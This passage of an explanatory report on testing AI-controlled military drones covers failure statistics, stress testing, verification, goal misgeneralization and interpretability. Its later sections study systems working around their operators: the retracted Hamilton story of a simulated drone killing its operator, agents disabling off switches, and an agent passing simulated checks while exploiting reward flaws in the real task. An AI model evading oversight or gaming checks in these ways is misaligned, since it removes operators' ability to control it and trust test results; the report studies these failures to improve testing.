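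The formula relies on three assumptions. First, the runs must be independent. If a simulator replays the same night 10,000 times with the same random numbers, that counts as one run. Second, the runs must be a fair sample of the conditions in which troops will use the drone. Third, the controller must stay the same. The X-62A's safety pilots never had to take over in 21 test flights. If the software had stayed the same, that record would put an upper limit of 13% on the chance of a takeover per flight. But the teams kept rewriting the software between flights, so the record does not support even that limit for the final version.

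### Failures that need a trigger

Malfunctions often come close to meeting the second assumption, because a worn bearing can fail on the range as easily as in the field. A wrong objective often doesn't meet it, because the misbehavior may appear only in particular situations. The drone that learned to attack anyone who comes through the north gate at night behaves correctly until a delivery crew uses that gate at night.

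Suppose a delivery crew appears in 1 test night in 100,000, because the engineers who wrote the scenarios thought mostly about attackers. The chance that 10,000 test nights include at least one crew is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

The program therefore has about a 90% chance of recording no failures. If it does, testers who apply the formula will report a failure rate below 1 in 3,300. If the real base gets a night delivery on 1 mission in 100, the true failure rate is 1 in 100, more than 30 times the reported limit. At that rate, a drone that flies every night would attack three or four crews a year.

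| How often the trigger appears in tests | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 run in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 run in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3,000,000 |
| Never | 0% | No number is enough |

The last row is a realistic case for learned controllers, because testers may draw their scenarios from the same library as the developers. (Some AI models can also recognize that they are in a test, which makes the absence of a test the trigger.)

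Testers who suspect a trigger can do much better by creating it on purpose, though it is hard to know which trigger to choose. If they send in a delivery crew on each of 300 nights and the drone attacks none of them, the upper limit on the attack rate is about 1% per delivery. Since deliveries happen on 1 mission in 100, attacks on delivery crews can occur on at most about 1 mission in 10,000. For this trigger, 300 chosen nights are as informative as 30,000 random ones.

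### Too many conditions to try

In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense estimates that such a system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. It lists weather, terrain, bystanders, wildlife, enemy actions and friendly forces, which can vary in number, distance and timing. Just 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as "raining" or "delivery tonight", produce more than a billion combinations. A simulator that covers 10,000 nights each weekend would need more than 1,900 years to try each one.

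The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can change the output.

Programmers use a different measure, code coverage, which is the share of a program's lines that run during a test. This figure is nearly useless for a learned controller, which performs the same multiplications whether it is chasing an attacker or a delivery crew. A single quiet night of operation can therefore run almost every line. The test coverage that matters is the range of conditions in which testers understand what the drone does.

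### Choosing tests by design

Pentagon rules require programs to use scientific test design, which includes designed experiments. In a designed experiment, testers vary several factors at once in a planned pattern, so that each run provides information about all of them. For the guard drone, they might choose two settings each for the intruders' route, light, wind, radio reception and number of intruders. This gives 32 combinations, but a well-chosen 16 are enough to estimate the effect of each factor and the interaction between each pair, if interactions among three or more factors have little effect. If intruders at the north gate remove one box on average and those at the south fence remove six, the drone's fixation on the gate is obvious.

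Testers don't need to define failure exactly for this method, but they do need to measure the right outcome, such as missing boxes rather than interceptions.

The Department of Defense also recommends Bayesian statistics, which let testers count earlier evidence toward a new conclusion. A program with 20,000 clean simulated nights might then need only 10,000 more. This is reasonable if the earlier nights were a fair sample. But if everyone in them came through the north gate to attack, they don't show how the system behaves in other situations, and testers have fewer new nights in which to find out.

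Combinatorial testing is a way of covering many factors cheaply. Testers choose a small set of runs in which every pair of settings appears together at least once. With 30 yes-or-no conditions, 8 runs are enough, compared with a billion for every combination. The method works well when one or two conditions are enough to cause a fault. Here is a complete set for three factors:

| Run | Route | Time | Who comes |
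|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North gate | Day | Delivery crew |
| 2 | North gate | Night | Attacker |
| 3 | South fence | Day | Attacker |
| 4 | South fence | Night | Delivery crew |

The four runs cover every pair of conditions, but the drone that attacks anyone at the north gate at night passes them all. Its fault shows only when three conditions combine, with a delivery crew arriving at the north gate at night. Testing every triple would catch it but would take more runs. Testers must also be able to tell a wrongful attack from a proper one in each run, and must have thought to include "who comes" as a factor.

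In boundary search, testers begin with widely spaced conditions, then concentrate on places where the drone's behavior changes sharply. Suppose the drone responds to an intruder at the north gate but not to one 2,000 meters along the fence. Testers try the midpoint, keep whichever half contains the change, and repeat. After 10 runs they know to within about 2 meters where the drone stops responding. Outlier search is similar but uses statistics, such as distance from the average, to flag individual runs that look unusual.

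These two searches require the least advance knowledge, because testers need only record behavior and can decide afterward whether a change is a fault. For example, a drone that ignores distant intruders might be fixated on the gate, or it might be saving fuel for good reason. But neither search would find a fault that is present everywhere, such as the ambush, because it has no boundary and produces no outliers.

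### Letting an opponent choose

In adversarial testing, people or software play an enemy who looks for weaknesses. Human intruders who fail at the north gate will try somewhere else, and within a few days they will probably find the unguarded fence. Adversarial testing is therefore one of the best ways to find the fixation on the gate, even if the testers don't suspect it beforehand.

Testers need to tell the opponents what counts as winning. If the opponents can win only by removing boxes, they have no reason to discover that the drone attacks delivery crews. A second way to win, such as provoking the drone into attacking an unarmed mannequin, would give them a reason. This addition is also realistic, since Senator Gallego has warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger such incidents.

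Adaptive stress testing automates the opponent and asks for the most likely way to make a system fail. It uses reinforcement learning, the same kind of method that trained the drone, but the learner now controls the drone's surroundings:

1. Testers define a failure that a computer can recognize, such as an attack on a civilian.
2. At each step of a simulated night, the search algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a gust, a sensor error or an intruder's next move.
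3. The drone reacts, and the simulator moves on to the next step.
4. The algorithm receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as its reward, so unlikely events cost it more. It pays a large penalty if the night ends without a failure.
5. Over many nights, it learns to choose disturbances that lead to failure at the lowest cost.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the algorithm searches for the most probable path to failure. If three ordinary events, each with a probability of 0.1, can together cause an attack, that path scores about −6.9. A single gust with a probability of one in a million scores about −13.8. The algorithm therefore selects the path with the three ordinary events, which engineers should also examine first.

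The method has a good record in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision warning system for pilots that the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing. The researchers searched simulated encounters between two and three aircraft for the most likely near mid-air collisions. They also compared the prototypes with the older system that ACAS X was to replace, and gave the results to the developers. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Because the simulator was complicated, the algorithm chose the starting values for the simulator's random number generators instead of controlling each disturbance directly.

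*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) reports tests of software that predicts an aircraft's path. In one case, the software predicted a turn that continued about 3 nautical miles past where it should have ended.

A computer can easily recognize both failures because each is measured as a distance. It can recognize an attack on a civilian almost as easily, since the simulator labels civilians. It cannot check for "pursuing the wrong objective", so testers have to translate the objective into events that it can check. Comparing two systems may help. After retraining the drone, testers could search for nights on which the new controller attacks someone the old one would have left alone.

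The probabilities in step 4 can also cause the search to miss a trigger. If the simulator assigns a probability of zero to night deliveries, the algorithm will never try one, however long it searches. If the algorithm finds no failure, testers cannot apply the 3/n formula, because it selected the runs to look for failures rather than sampling them at random.

### Proving that a failure cannot happen

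Formal verification is an alternative to sampling. Engineers try to prove mathematically that a controller's output stays within limits for every input in a given range. If they succeed, no trigger in that range can push the output outside those limits.

The usual method is to calculate bounds on the network's output. Suppose a tiny network takes an input x between 0 and 1, copies it into two neurons, and subtracts one neuron from the other. The output is always 0. A verifier that treats the neurons separately allows each to take any value between 0 and 1, so it bounds the output between −1 and 1. To prove that the output stays below 0.3, the verifier divides the range of x into quarters. Within each quarter, each neuron's range is only 0.25 wide, so the output can be at most 0.25. Modern tools use tighter bounds and better splits, but the number of splits can still grow very quickly with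 the size of the problem.

These tools now work well on many networks in isolation. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude, settled 3,108. Verifiers can also have bugs. One early-stage entrant gave 955 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

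In the competition, the networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision have 300 neurons and five inputs, while the largest image classifier has 138 million parameters. The problems set for that classifier concern only small changes to the pixels of particular photographs. A proof of this kind might show that slight noise cannot make the drone mistake one photographed truck for a tank, but it would not cover a truck seen from another angle.

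Proving something about a drone's flight is harder, because each action changes what the controller observes next. The verifier has to follow every possible path, and its bounds get looser at each step. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call scalability the central obstacle. Their new tool handled 10 of 12 benchmark problems, more than any of the five other tools they tried. None of the six could determine whether a small quadcopter would reach its intended height. Its controller has 192 neurons, and the problem covers 50 steps, or five seconds of flight. If the guard drone makes 10 decisions a second, it takes 360,000 steps in a 10-hour night.

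Larger networks and faster tools will probably move this limit, but engineers also have to state what they want to prove. The current challenges listed in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) include scalability and the narrow range of properties that engineers can express. For a drone that sees through a camera, "Never fire within 200 meters of the buildings" is easy to write in terms of position, "Never fire at a delivery crew" is much harder, and "Guard the base" is harder still. The delivery crew rule is hard because nobody can list the pixel values of every image that shows a delivery crew.

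The Department of Defense similarly says in its AI guidebook that formal methods can rule out a hazardous state if analysts can identify it. Formal verification is therefore better suited to checking limits on where the drone may fly and fire than to checking what it is trying to achieve. A proof also applies only to a mathematical model of the drone and its surroundings, and that model may be inaccurate.

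### Finding out what to look for

Experts can identify hazards before testing through system-theoretic process analysis, in which they work through how each command could become dangerous, for example by coming too late or lasting too long. The Department of Defense describes a team that did this before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft with a neural network controller. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures.

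The result is encouraging because it came from analysis rather than more flights. An expert who asks when it would be dangerous for the guard drone to attack might well think of deliveries. Testers could then include deliveries as a factor in their combinations and as an event in the stress test, and the human opponents could use them to win. The quality of the analysis depends heavily on who takes part, so a program should include someone who knows the base's daily routine as well as people who know the controller.

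### When the controller keeps learning

All these methods test a particular controller. Some future systems may keep adjusting their parameters after fielding, which the Department of Defense calls dynamic learning. Test results for such a system apply only to the version tested. If 300 nights without a failure put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, that limit no longer applies once the controller changes. A program that updated its drones every night would have to run another 300 tests each day to maintain the limit by testing alone.

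A reasonable change in behavior can still cause trouble. In the department's example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. It might then avoid a safe dirt road, and testers might barely notice the change. A system can also forget what it learned in training. If the guard drone spends 200 quiet nights watching one intruder at a time, it may lose the skills it needs to handle a massed attack. Skills for rare emergencies are most at risk because everyday experience doesn't refresh them.

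Banning such learning would let an enemy study and exploit a drone that never adapts. A compromise is to collect experience in the field but install a new controller only after it passes a fixed set of tests, including the rare emergencies. Each version then stays the same long enough for testers to learn something about it.

The department also expects future autonomous systems to need testing after fielding, because many serious failures are too rare to appear beforehand. A fleet of 100 drones flying for 300 nights completes 30,000 missions, the number the formula requires for a limit of 1 in 10,000. These missions include real deliveries and real weather, although drones that use the same controller and fly in the same storm are not fully independent. But when the trigger finally appears, a real delivery crew at the gate will be at risk.

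## Can testers find out what a learned controller is pursuing?

Testers can often find out which of several suspected objectives a controller is pursuing by creating a situation where those objectives lead to different behavior. They cannot yet read an objective directly from the software, and they can miss an objective nobody has thought of.

### Emergent behavior and emergent objectives

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires testers to analyze emergent behavior. The glossary of the department's guidebook on autonomous systems defines emergent behavior as coherent patterns that are difficult or impossible to predict from how a system's components behave.

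Such a pattern doesn't have to serve a goal. Suppose ten guard drones take off together at dusk, and each flies home to recharge when its battery falls to 20%. All ten leave the fence at about 2 a.m., which creates a gap in coverage that nobody programmed. If the crew staggers the takeoffs, the gap disappears, and the drones do nothing to restore it.

An emergent objective is a narrower concept than emergent behavior, which is any behavior that engineers failed to predict. If the crew blocks the path of the drone fixated on the north gate, the drone takes another path to the gate. Testers who identify such an objective can predict what the system will do next.

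The department defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals independently of external control. Its guidebook has no method specifically for finding out which goals a system has learned, though adversarial testing and cognitive instrumentation can both help.

### Why the same flights fit many objectives

Suppose the engineers have cured the fixation on the gate by training the drone with intruders from every side. But the team that built the simulator gave every intruder a flashlight, and the testers' role-players carry flashlights too. Two objectives now fit everything the drone has ever done:

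| Situation | If the drone pursues intruders | If the drone pursues lights |
|---|---|---|
| Every test: an intruder with a flashlight, on any route and in any weather | Flies to the intruder | Flies to the intruder |
| In the field: an intruder without a flashlight | Flies to the intruder | Keeps patrolling |
| In the field: an unlit intruder, and a sentry with a flashlight | Flies to the intruder | Flies to the sentry |

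A little algebra shows how weak the test evidence is. Let *a* be the value of reaching an intruder, *b* the value of reaching a light, and 1 the cost of the fuel for the flight. The drone flies to every intruder with a flashlight, so the testers can conclude that

a + b > 1.

Infinitely many pairs of values satisfy this inequality, including a = 10 and b = 0, a = 0 and b = 10, and a = 5 and b = 5. Another thousand nights of testing with flashlights would produce the same inequality.

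Amin and Singh (2016) studied this problem in general in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from behavior to the reward function that would explain it, but in a single environment, infinitely many reward functions may explain the same policy. Some differences between these functions don't matter. For example, doubling every value, including the penalty for using fuel, doesn't change the best behavior in any environment, so testers can't detect it by experiment and don't need to.

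The remaining ambiguity comes from the choice of environment, so testers can reduce it by changing the environment. For example, they could put an unlit intruder to the west of the drone and a lamp on a pole equally far to the east. If the drone flies to the lamp, then b > a, which rules out the first and third pairs above. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can create any environment needs only a small number of them to identify the reward as fully as behavior allows. If only certain environments are available, choosing each new one for the information it adds is close to the best strategy. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers the case where a human expert has to act in each environment, which makes every observation expensive, as on a test range.

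These proofs assume that the agent always behaves optimally. A real drone makes mistakes, so a single flight to the lamp could be an error, and testers have to give the drone the same choice repeatedly. A reward function inferred this way also only summarizes the drone's behavior, since the finished controller doesn't contain a reward function.

### The coin experiments

Langosco and colleagues showed in 2021 that trained agents can settle on the wrong one of two such objectives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, still uses their result as its example of goal misgeneralization.

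They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. Software continually generated new levels, so an agent could not succeed by memorizing a path. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

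A success rate alone can fail to show what a controller is pursuing. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent that runs through a level often touches the coin by accident. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Likewise, a drone that pursues lights will sometimes run into an unlit intruder, so testers should compare its record with that of a drone that cannot detect people.

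Langosco and colleagues also had to determine whether "move right" or "go to the wall" better explained the agent's behavior, because both predict the same actions in an ordinary level. To test this, they made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, which supports "move right".

It is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following color over shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports similar maze experiments in which shape usually mattered more than color.

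More varied training helps, but how much is needed depends on the task. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the fault. Shah and colleagues found that varying its position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in one corner of a maze. When training levels were chosen at random, the mouse kept heading for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of them. A contractor's assurance that "some" simulated intruders carried no flashlight therefore doesn't show that there were enough such intruders.

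Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results by letting an algorithm choose training levels where the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese does worst when the cheese is far from the corner, so the algorithm picks more of those levels. This worked in the corner maze when only 1% of the available levels had the cheese outside the corner, but was less reliable when such levels were rarer. In a harder game with keys and chests, one version of the algorithm did worse than choosing levels at random because it misjudged the best possible score.

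### Breaking the correlations

These experiments suggest a practical test for the guard drone:

1. List the features that went along with reward in training, such as flashlights, running, dark clothing and movement toward the buildings. The developer's scenario files are the best source.
2. Build scenes that separate two features, such as the unlit intruder and the lamp, with equal distance and wind.
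3. Check that the drone is capable of the intended behavior there. If it ignores the unlit intruder, give that intruder a flashlight and see whether the drone can reach the same spot.
4. Repeat each scene and swap the positions. If the drone flies to the lamp in 18 of 20 trials, chance is a poor explanation, because a coin would come up heads that often only about once in 5,000 attempts.

The Department of Defense's guidebook comes close to this question with its example of a vehicle that may stop whenever it sees a certain shade of red, whether or not there is a stop sign. A tester could check whether the vehicle responds to the color or the sign by showing it a red billboard and then a gray stop sign. In a hypothetical scenario from Colijn and Podar, a surveillance drone meant to track enemy movements follows aid convoys instead. If every enemy column in training consisted of trucks driving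 in a line, testers could show the drone an enemy column on foot and a line of civilian trucks.

With many features, testing every pair takes too many trials, but Brown and Young's results suggest that testers could test some pairs and predict the rest. They trained agents to reach a particular object, such as a red cross, and gave some of them a second goal afterward. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. For 108 agents, a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the pairs held back for checking, even though nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects.

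In their model, the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

A difference of 1 gives a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Suppose the drone picks a lamp over a running person 73% of the time, and a running person over a parked truck 73% of the time. Under the model, the drone should then pick the lamp over the truck 88% of the time. If testers observe about 88%, they can rank the other objects from a sample of the pairs. If they observe 50%, no single ranking describes the drone's choices, and they need to find out what else affects them.

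Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after a second stage that didn't reward them, so retraining may not remove an unwanted preference. If engineers retrain a guard drone with unlit intruders, it may still be drawn to lights, so testers should repeat the lamp test afterward. They should also ask what the controller was trained on first, because a contractor that reused software from another project may consider that earlier training irrelevant.

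The weak point is that the list in step 1 may be incomplete. If testers don't notice that every simulated intruder carried a flashlight, they won't think to test the controller with a lamp on a pole. Examining the controller's internal workings may help them identify features they would otherwise overlook.

### Looking inside the controller

Cognitive instrumentation is the Pentagon's term for recording a system's internal states to learn why it acted as it did. In its September 2025 guidebook, the department recommends building in tools that record the system's sensor readings, its internal representation of the surroundings and the steps that lead to each decision. Analysts then display these data and vary the test conditions to see what changes. The purpose is to distinguish causes of bad behavior, such as coding errors, inadequate algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty sensors.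 The department does not list a wrong objective among its examples, though the flashlights could count as a training data problem.

This works well for a hand-written route planner, whose log might list the detected intruders, the distance to each and the one the planner chose. A learned controller's log consists of unlabeled numbers. If one layer of its network holds 32,768 values and the controller acts 10 times a second, logging that layer produces about 11.8 billion numbers in a 10-hour night. The department warns of data overload and high costs. It also acknowledges that the recordings may not be enough to make AI components understandable and that resources for cognitive instrumentation are lacking. It refers readers to a 2019 paper on explainable AI.

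Researchers have made more progress with small game-playing networks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had learned to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. A layer halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a grid of values that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of them, the high values followed the cheese when the researchers moved it.

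To check that these channels affected behavior, the researchers replaced their values with ones recorded in another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at a key junction in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The researchers could also often send the mouse to a chosen part of the maze by changing just one of the layer's 32,768 values. But moving the actual cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than any edit, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways they hadn't found.

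Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans as well as targets in an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal values which way the agent would later push a box from each square. Together, the predictions traced whole routes, which improved when the agent had extra time before moving. The researchers then edited the values to make the agent take a longer route than it otherwise would. This worked in 90% to 99% of trials for the agent's own path and 56% to 81% for a box's path, depending on the layer edited. Edits in random directions worked far less often.

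Testers could use a similar probe to see where the guard drone is about to fly before it turns. They could present an unlit intruder and a lamp, read the planned route, and stop the flight early. But they would need to train the probe on their own controller, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

Testers can also learn from what a network does not represent. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin. If probes find a representation of lights in the drone's controller but none of people, testers have good reason to suspect that it pursues lights. This evidence is weaker than a flight test, because a probe can miss information that the network stores in an unexpected form.

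Reading the wrong component can also mislead testers. In Langosco and colleagues' agent, a part of the network called the critic estimated future reward during training. Its estimates were highest at the end wall, but the agent ran straight through that wall, so a tester who relied on the critic would have identified the wrong objective.

Two 2026 papers apply these methods to robots controlled by much larger networks, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Such robots do very well on standard tests but can fail when someone merely moves the camera, so *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* looks for changes inside the network that accompany a failed task. *RoboIRS* compares the network's internal values from successful and failed attempts and uses the difference to steer the robot without retraining it.

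It is easier to change a robot's actions than its goal. *ManipScope* (2026) replaced a network's internal representation of the near future with one from a task that had a different target. The commands to the robot's joints changed by 0.030 radians on average, or about 1.7 degrees. But the commanded movement shifted only 0.56 millimeters toward the other target relative to the original one, and the margin of error included zero. A tester who checked only whether the robot's actions changed would have concluded, without good evidence, that the edit had changed its goal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, warns that steering can suppress a symptom without changing the underlying computation.

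For now, internal evidence is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. If an engineer finds that part of the drone's network responds strongly to lights, testers can put a lamp on a pole the next night and see how the drone responds.

### Would testing outcomes be enough?

Someone could accept all these results and still object to the word "objective", because a small controller may have only a few reflexes, like a moth that flies to a lamp without pursuing anything. Mini and colleagues' network lends this view some support. Using just three distances in the maze, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would go to the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The rule "head for the top right unless the cheese is close" describes much of the mouse's behavior.

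Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to decide when it is appropriate to describe an agent as having a goal. They compared how well two kinds of explanation predicted an agent's recorded path in a small grid. In one, the agent was heading for some square, and in the other, it followed a fixed rule for moving from each square. The goal explanation had a probability above 0.999 for an agent that reliably went to the goal's old location, and about 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and got lost when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so testers couldn't run it for a real drone.

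If "flies toward lights" predicts the drone's behavior, testers don't need to settle whether it is a reflex or an objective. Describing the behavior as a goal is shorter when the drone reaches the same lamp by many routes, because a list of reflexes needs an entry for each route.

A more practical objection is that testers should measure whether the base stays secure and ignore objectives. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives this some formal support by pointing out that uncertainty about a reward function is harmless if every candidate leads to the same outcome in the intended use. If the drone guards a pitch-dark tunnel that nobody can enter without a light, pursuing lights has the same result as pursuing intruders. Outcome tests are enough for a system with such a narrow and stable job,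 and they are cheaper.

At an outdoor base in wartime, a drone that flies toward lights could miss attackers who turn off their flashlights. Outcome tests show what happens in the conditions testers tried. Knowing the drone's objective also helps them decide which of the billions of other conditions to try next. Once they know that it flies toward lights, they can test it with sentries' flashlights, truck headlights, flares and burning vehicles. They can also warn the base commander that an enemy could lure the drone away from the fence with a lamp.

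## Would tests show a system working around its operator?

Existing tests can show that an operator's commands work and that the operator has time to give them, but they probably would not show that a controller had learned to avoid those commands. To find that out, testers would have to vary what the operator does and see whether the controller's behavior changes. The Pentagon's operational testing manual doesn't include such a test.

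### The drone that never turned on its operator

The most famous example of such a controller is a simulated drone that never existed. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missiles, but its operator sometimes refused permission to attack. According to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* (2023), Hamilton said that the drone killed the operator and, after losing points for this in further training, destroyed the communication tower that relayed the operator's orders.

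Tuquero (2023) reports in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* that an Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation. On June 2 the society published a correction in which Hamilton admitted misspeaking and called the story a thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible.

The story is therefore not evidence about any real system, and experts differed on how seriously to take it as a hypothetical. Paul Scharre, who helped develop the Pentagon's policy on autonomous systems, told DefenseScoop that trained agents rarely understand their situation and turn against a controller. More often, he said, they take directions literally or find a flaw in the reward, like a Tetris program that paused the game just before losing. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial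 Intelligence Center, thought the story could not have happened as told and said the review under Directive 3000.09 "would have caught anything like this".

The directive's text doesn't support that much confidence. It requires that people can deactivate a system, but it doesn't require reviewers to ask what reward a controller receives when its operator refuses permission. Scharre's explanation is more useful to testers, because a system can behave this way just by following its reward literally. Hamilton's version would also need a simulator in which the drone can damage the operator or the tower, and few engineers would have a reason to build one. A simulator that models terrain and radio reception is enough for a guard drone to drift behind a hill.

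### What a veto costs the drone

Suppose the guard drone must request approval before each interception. An interception earns 10 points, and the operator vetoes 30% of requests. Waiting for the answer is then worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points,

while intercepting without waiting is worth 10. Training favors not waiting, by 3 points.

An expected penalty of more than 3 points reverses the choice. If the simulator registers only one violation in four, the penalty for each registered violation has to exceed 12 points.

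Delay adds to the incentive. If 10% of approved intruders escape while the operator is deciding, waiting is worth only 6.3 points. Even if the operator never vetoes anything, the drone then loses an average of 1 point per request.

The second half of Hamilton's story shows that penalties apply only to behavior the designers thought of. Suppose they deduct 4 points for ignoring a working radio link but let the drone act alone when the link is down. Ignoring the operator now earns 6 points, less than waiting, but an interception out of radio contact still earns 10. The designers could remove the incentive to lose contact by awarding no points for any unapproved interception, but then the drone would earn nothing for defending the base when an enemy jams the link.

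### Whether training counts the interruptions

The choice of training algorithm also matters. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it inside. If this happens on half its trips, the robot may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended. They call an agent safely interruptible if such interruptions don't distort what it eventually learns, so that it comes to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

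The paper compares two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both estimate the total future reward of each action in each situation. They update an estimate by adding the reward just received to the estimated value of what comes next. Q-learning takes that value from the best available next action, while Sarsa takes it from the action the agent actually takes next, even if an operator forced it.

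Suppose the guard drone's best action at the fence is worth 10 points, but the operator recalls the drone from there 30% of the time, and a recall is worth nothing. Behind the hill, recalls never arrive, but the best action is worth only 8 points.

| Algorithm | Value of the fence | Value of the hill | Where the drone learns to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 8 | Fence |
| Standard Sarsa | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 8 | Hill |

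Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the limit but standard Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be made safely interruptible by updating on the action the agent would have chosen instead of the forced one. The proofs assume a finite number of situations and an agent that tries every action in each situation infinitely often. For the agent to do this, interruptions must sometimes fail to take effect during training, though less and less often. The proofs also assume a correct reward function, so the result doesn't help with the ambush.

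It may not help with the hill either. The guard drone's engineers used a policy-search algorithm, which adjusts a policy directly, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy gradient, a common method of this type, among those that are not safely interruptible without changes.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested four algorithms in a small grid world where a supervisor might stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and one version of Sarsa left the switch alone. Another version of Sarsa disabled it, as did an evolution strategy, which searches directly for the policies with the highest scores. The two algorithms that left the switch alone also ignored a hazard in a second grid world, walking into it even though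 it made their later moves erratic.

The effect of an override on training also depends on how engineers record it. If the training data treat it as a change to the agent's action, it doesn't affect what Q-learning learns. If they treat it as an event in the agent's surroundings, Q-learning learns from it as it would from any other obstacle. The guard drone's vetoes are probably the second kind, because the drone's action is to send a request and the veto is the response. Testers should therefore ask the contractor which algorithm it used and how the training data represented vetoes.

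Another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments shows how a simulation test can mislead. A supervisor first simulated how the agent would behave, and stopped it in the real task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy produced an agent that behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning produced agents that exploited it in both, so the supervisor kept stopping them. Langlois and Everitt consider these agents arguably preferable, despite their lower scores, because they make the flaw obvious. A clean simulation record is weak evidence of proper behavior in the real world if the controller can distinguish the two and its training rewarded it for passing the check.

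### When waiting is worth more

In the veto calculation, a veto lowers the system's score and gives it no information, much as bad weather would. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed in *The Off-Switch Game* that a robot that treats a person's decision as a random event never does better by waiting for it than by taking the better of two other options, acting at once or shutting down. They proposed building robots that try to maximize what the person values, are uncertain what that is, and treat the person's decision as evidence about it.

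A guard drone designed this way might spot someone who has a 70% chance of being an attacker and a 30% chance of being a delivery worker. The drone gains 10 points for stopping an attacker and loses 20 for attacking a delivery worker.

- Attacking at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point.
- Standing down is worth 0.
- Asking an operator who always decides correctly is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, because the operator stops every attack on a delivery worker.

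Waiting now scores 6 points higher than the next-best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such a robot always has an incentive to leave its off switch working if the human is rational and the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad.

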